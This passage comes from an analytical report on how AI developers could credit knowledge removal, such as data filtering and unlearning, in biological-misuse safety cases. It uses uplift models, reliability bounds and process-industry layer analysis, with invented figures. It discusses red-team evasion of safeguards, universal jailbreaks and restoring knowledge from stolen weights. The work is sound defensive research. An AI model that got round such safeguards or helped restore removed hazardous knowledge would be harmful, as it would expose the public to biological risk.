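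The safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who makes Q requests per week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests of an assistant without safeguards. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) weeks longer, so the novice reaches the same chance of success that much later.

As an invented example, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, safeguards double the time everything takes, and nobody succeeds with only five weeks' use of an assistant without safeguards.

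| How long the novice will work | Share of novices | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 20 weeks | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | – | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Each figure in the last column is the previous column's figure for half the time. A novice gets as far in 40 weeks with the guarded assistant as in 20 weeks with the unguarded one. The unguarded assistant adds 3.5 successes a year to the baseline, and the guarded one adds 0.5.

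Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some of them are false, though a developer can make them all conservative. One is that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. Under this assumption, if evading the safeguards takes long enough, the equation gives the guarded assistant's users a lower chance of success than people with no assistant, which is a negative uplift. In reality, those users would stop using the assistant, so the developer should never let the post-mitigation curve fall below the baseline curve.

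Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of work by the AI Security Institute. The developer therefore tests some safeguards separately and combines the results. For example, red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test even when the system would have banned them. The developer then adds a time penalty based on how long a second team needs to get round the identity checks.

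### Two places where removal could enter

The example safety case gives no credit for removal. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model without safeguards would meaningfully help a novice, which rules out an inability argument, and none of their safeguards removes knowledge from the model. They discuss data filtering and unlearning only in an appendix, where they describe the effectiveness of data filtering as an open question and current unlearning methods as fragile.

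To account for removal, the virology developer could lower the pre-mitigation curve, because a novice with the treated model is less likely to succeed after a given time even if nothing blocks their requests. Or it could keep the untreated model's curve and increase the evasion cost, because the novice now has to spend time finding papers, rewording questions or restoring the knowledge. Clymer and colleagues reason similarly about measures outside the model, such as making infrastructure harder to attack, which they say lower either the damage from a success or the chance of success, rather than raising the evasion cost.

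In the example above, suppose removal lowers the chance of success with an unguarded assistant from 2 to 1 percent after 10 weeks, from 6 to 5 percent after 20 weeks and from 12 to 10 percent after 40. Without other safeguards, removal would prevent 1.1 successes a year. With the other safeguards, expected successes fall from 1.2 to 0.8 a year, so the credit for removal is 0.4 successes a year.

The developer may credit removal in only one of the two places, since using both would count the same missing knowledge twice. This could happen by accident when it grades the red team's results. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's. If the developer has already lowered the curve for removal, an answer should score 1 when it matches the treated model's answer without safeguards. If graders compare it with the untreated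 model's answer instead, they will mark it down for the missing virology. The red team will then seem to need more time to get past the safeguards, which credits the removal a second time.

Lowering the curve suits removal that the novice cannot undo. If they can neither find nor restore a missing fact, their chance of success may be limited however long they work, whereas an evasion cost only delays success. Increasing the evasion cost suits unlearning that hides knowledge, because the novice can recover that knowledge with enough effort. This approach also fits the red team's method, which already measures effort.

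The choice matters again if the other safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets any question past the safeguards. They assume that the assistant then behaves like the pre-mitigation model. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for a developer that can respond within one month. If the virology developer has lowered the curve to account for removal, its simulation will assume that the jailbroken assistant behaves like the treated model, and will show risk rising more slowly. That is correct only if the jailbreak doesn't also restore the removed knowledge, so a developer with an unlearned model should also run the simulation with the untreated model's curve.

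### An allowance for being wrong

All these calculations assume the assessor knows the failure rate for removal. In practice the assessor might be only fairly confident that the rate is below some figure. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to turn such a belief into a single cautious number.

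Suppose that an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic view consistent with this is that the rate is exactly y if the expert is right and 100 percent if the expert is wrong. The expected failure rate is then at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

With 90 percent confidence that removal fails on at most 1 percent of attempts, x is 0.1 and y is 0.01, so the bound is 10.9 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the 10 percent doubt about the claim. Cutting the claimed failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the bound only to about 10.1 percent, while raising the confidence from 90 to 99 percent would lower it to about 2 percent. A developer with a good test result therefore gains more from making the result more credible than from improving it.

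Bishop and colleagues call the bound very conservative and think it is unlikely to be useful in practice when it rests only on an expert's prior belief. To claim a failure rate of one in a thousand, the expert would need 99.91 percent confidence in a rate of one in ten thousand. It is also harsh to assume that removal fails on every attempt if the claim is wrong, since even poor unlearning might stop some casual users.

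The bound falls quickly as the system runs without failing. If an expert is 90 percent confident in a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the bound starts at about 10 percent, then drops to 0.13 percent after 50 uses without a failure and to 0.09 percent after 100. Strigini (2023) explains that even if the system is among the 10 percent of cases where the expert is wrong, a long run of safe operation shows that it can't be very bad.

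The virology developer cannot simply apply this improvement, because Bishop and colleagues require the tests to represent real use and the graders to recognise every failure. A hundred failed attacks by one red team do not represent what attackers will do after somebody publishes a better way to restore knowledge. The attacks may also be variations on a few ideas, and dependence between tests can make a run without failures likely even when the true failure rate is worse than claimed (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022). More tests of the same kind would reduce the doubt from a small sample, but not the doubt about whether the testers know the best attack. To reduce that, the developer needs different testers with more resources.

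### How process engineers credit layers

Chemical plants and fuel depots have for decades used a simple method for crediting safeguards, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a worked example from a draft international standard, in which a reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years and the loss could cause a fire.

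| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water | 0.1 per year |
| Controls on ignition sources | 0.1 |
| Automatic control of the steam supply | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator response | 0.1 |
| Restricted access to the area | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.0000001 per year |

The analysts then consider a second cause, a failure of the automatic steam control itself. They remove that control from the list of layers because it cannot protect against its own failure, and the result is ten times worse. A layer's credit therefore depends on the event being analyzed. When the virology developer analyzes stolen weights, it should likewise remove the classifiers and identity checks from the list.

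The draft standard counts a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90 percent of the time. The safeguard must also guard against one specific hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, work dependably and be open to regular checks. UK guidance for fuel depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, similarly requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. In the simplest form of the analysis, if two layers share a sensor, a valve or an operator, the company cannot claim separate credit for both.

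These rules also cap the credit. Under the UK guidance, a company can claim at most a tenfold reduction for instrumented protection that does not comply with the industry's safety standard. The guidance also limits the reliability a company can claim for an ordinary control system, even if its past performance looks better, unless the company designed and runs the whole system to the standard. The limit exists because engineers may modify such a system without the strict checks that apply to safety equipment, so its past performance may not predict how it will perform later.

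Removal would struggle to qualify. A method that fails on 20 percent of attempts reduces the risk only fivefold, which is below the draft's minimum. Many removal methods also use the same list of hazards as the classifiers, so a gap in the list could weaken both. Removal does better on specificity, because the developer aims it at one kind of knowledge, and on auditability, because testers can repeat a recovery test after each update. Whatever the test results, an assessor who followed process-industry practice would credit removal with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, because no established engineering standard for removal exists to justify a higher credit.

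The method has known weaknesses. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* examined studies of fuel tank overfilling after the Buncefield fuel depot incident. According to the UK guidance, the review found that companies had missed some events that could start an overflow, so they may have underestimated how often they would need their safeguards. Overlooking a route to harm in the virology case could lead to the same underestimate.

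The larger problem is that LOPA assumes its protection layers fail independently. Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) slides describe it as poorly suited to complex systems because dependent failures violate its assumptions. Where engineers cannot ignore dependence, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends other methods, such as fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of faults lead to an accident. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) notes that once engineers count cyberattacks among the causes of failure, they can no longer assume that a plant's control and safety systems fail independently. Misuse of an AI model is more like a cyberattack than a broken valve, because a person is looking for a way to defeat several layers at once. The assessor can adopt LOPA's entry rules and its cap, but should not multiply the layers' failure probabilities as LOPA does.

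### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the virology developer's other layers together fail on 10 percent of attempts and that removal fails on 20 percent. As before, ρ is the correlation between removal's failures and those of the other layers. The untreated model with no safeguards would help with every attempt.

| Situation | Failure rate without removal | Failure rate with removal | Credit, in percentage points |
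|---|---|---|---|
| Online service, independent failures | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| Online service, ρ = 0.5 | 10% | 8% | 2 |
| Online service, ρ unknown | 10% | 0–10% | 0–10 |
| Public or stolen weights | 100% | 20% | 80 |
| Public or stolen weights, 80% confidence in the 20% figure | 100% | up to 36% | at least 64 |

At ρ = 0.5, the formula for correlated failures gives a joint rate of 8 percent (2 percent plus half of 12 percent). Removal still stops 80 percent of all attempts, but it earns only a quarter of the credit it would if the failures were independent. If the developer has not measured the overlap, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent, the smaller of the two failure rates. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, recommends using this whole range unless the developer has demonstrated independence. A cautious assessor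 would then assume 10 percent and give removal no credit for the online service.

Removal should get much more credit when an attacker has the weights, because the other layers then fail every time. But the remaining risk is also larger, since at least 20 percent of attempts get through when the weights are public, compared with at most 10 percent for the online service. A developer should therefore not cite the larger credit as a reason to publish the weights.

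The last row applies the bound of Bishop and colleagues, with x and y both 0.2. If the assessor assumes that removal does nothing whenever the claim is wrong, the guaranteed credit is the ordinary credit multiplied by the confidence, so 80 points become 64. For the online service, with the same doubt about removal, 8 points become 6.4 and 2 points become 1.6.

Multiplying cautious failure rates for different layers does not give a cautious result when the reasons for doubting them are the same. Suppose the assessor has 80 percent confidence in each of the figures for removal and for the other layers, and that removal and the other layers fail independently if the figures are right. Applying the bound to each figure gives failure rates of 36 percent and 28 percent, which multiply to about 10 percent. But if one red team tested everything, a single weakness in that team could make both figures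 wrong together. In the worst case, the joint failure rate is then 2 percent with probability 0.8 and 100 percent with probability 0.2, which averages 21.6 percent.

The 20 percent figure also has to come from testers with the same access as the attacker. Suppose 5 percent of attempts come from people with stolen weights, and ρ is 0.5 for everyone else. If removal fails on only 20 percent of the attempts with stolen weights, its overall credit is 5.9 points, of which 4 come from those attempts. If the developer instead uses unlearning that fails on 90 percent of them, the credit drops to 2.4 points.

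The credit also depends on what the developer counts as one attempt. If an attempt is a single prompt, a persistent user can make hundreds. At a failure rate of 8 percent per attempt, a user who makes ten independent attempts has about a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 65 percent at a failure rate of 10 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that truly lacks a fact will lack it every time, so the developer should measure success over a whole project rather than extrapolate from single prompts.

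### Four tests

To get figures like these for its own service, the developer needs to test the system in four conditions. The table uses the same invented results, with a correlation of 0.5.

| | Other layers off | Other layers on |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 100% of attempts succeed | 10% succeed |
| Treated model | 20% succeed | 8% succeed |

The first column shows what removal achieves alone. This figure applies to an attacker who has the weights, provided the testers could fine-tune the model. The second column shows removal's credit on the online service, which is 2 points (10 minus 8). Developers often have results only for the treated model without safeguards and for the complete system. The assessor can't calculate the credit from these because the calculation also requires a result for the safeguards without removal.

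The condition with neither safeguard is also necessary, because a real untreated model fails on some attempts. If it gives useless answers to 10 percent of them, removal alone cuts the success rate to 20 percent from 90, not from 100.

Testers should develop a new attack for each condition and spend the same amount of time on each, because an attack that works on one version may work poorly on another. Testing safeguards one at a time can also give a misleading estimate of how the full stack affects legitimate users. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from such tests that their stack would refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but it refused 83 percent. The virology developer should therefore put some ordinary biology questions through all four conditions and record how much each layer hinders legitimate users.

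Different testers should be randomly assigned to the treated and untreated models. A tester who has seen the untreated model's answer knows what to look for and can tell when the treated model is wrong, which a novice couldn't do. Clymer and colleagues discuss a related problem in their own tests, where red-teamers who know the target answer might put it in the prompt and get the model to repeat it. They say the developer should detect and forbid this. A removal test should forbid pasting in the answer but allow pasting in a published paper, since a real user could do the latter.

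A good test has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 8 percent, the developer would need about 3,200 unrelated attempts in each condition. With 1,000 in each, an observed credit of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Srivastava illustrates how much a small test can reduce the credit with an invented comparison in which 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without a control and 1 of 80 with it. The observed reduction is 24-fold, but it falls to about 2.4-fold if the assessor uses the lowest plausible rate without the control and the highest plausible rate with it.

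The comparison shows the effect of removal only if the two versions are otherwise identical. A developer that filtered its training data has no version trained on unfiltered data, and training one at full size may be too expensive. It could train two smaller models, one with filtering and one without, and treat the result as an estimate, with a wider margin of error for the difference in scale.

### The case against a single number

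Even after all four tests, several inputs to the calculation remain guesses. Experts have to estimate how many people will try to make a dangerous virus, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than having no model. For example, an estimate of 0.4 prevented attacks a year would become 0.8 if the assumed number of attempts doubled.

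The problem is worse for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety engineers usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity. If a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any reduction short of zero probability would then leave the risk infinite, so the calculation could not distinguish good removal from bad. This objection is weaker for the kind of event the virology developer's threshold describes, a virus attack with a large but limited death toll.

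Past assessments also give reason for modesty. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that an assessment made before operation can be badly wrong despite thorough and costly checks.

Srivastava instead proposes grading the evidence for each safeguard, without producing an overall risk score. The assessor records the remaining risk as an upper limit or openly declines to estimate it, and never treats an unanswered question as a sign of safety. Each safeguard is placed on a four-level ladder, which could apply to the virology developer's removal claim as follows.

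| Level | What it requires | For removal |
|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and the developer has recorded it | The developer states that it filtered its data |
| L1, designed | Reviewers have checked the design | Virologists have reviewed the list of hazards and a sample of what the filter missed |
| L2, observed | Tests meet thresholds that the developer fixed in advance, after allowing for sampling error | Skilled testers tried to restore the knowledge and stayed below the threshold |
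| L3, verified | An independent party has verified the test evidence | An outside laboratory checked the recovery tests, with access to the weights |

For a harm as serious as this one, Srivastava would give no credit below L2 and would expect L3. A control that misses its threshold stays at L1 however much testing the developer has done. The ladder needs some adaptation for removal, because Srivastava designed it for controls that operate outside the model's judgement, such as a limit on which actions an AI agent may take. The ladder is also one independent researcher's proposal, and Srivastava says nobody has validated it empirically.

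Grades have faults too. Two assessors can both call a removal claim "verified" even though their estimates of the remaining risk differ tenfold. A grade also cannot show that a credit of 8 points shrinks to 2 when failures overlap, which is the most useful finding from the worked example. Grades can hide excessive caution as easily as carelessness. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening developers unnecessarily.

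Process engineers have found a workable compromise in using rough values. Most of the values in Frederickson's example are powers of ten chosen by a team with experience of the plant, so they are clearly not precise measurements. An assessor could treat removal similarly, giving no credit by default, credit for less than a tenfold reduction when the four tests support it, and credit for a tenfold reduction at most.

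Nuclear regulators made a comparable decision about the UK's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that the original plan required the reactor's main protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the weaker figure on largely qualitative evidence, and extensive testing after licensing supported it. But Bishop and colleagues note that nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in the figure or how confident they needed to be. The virology developer's safety case should state both, along with a range for the credit and the correlation and type of access that the range assumes.
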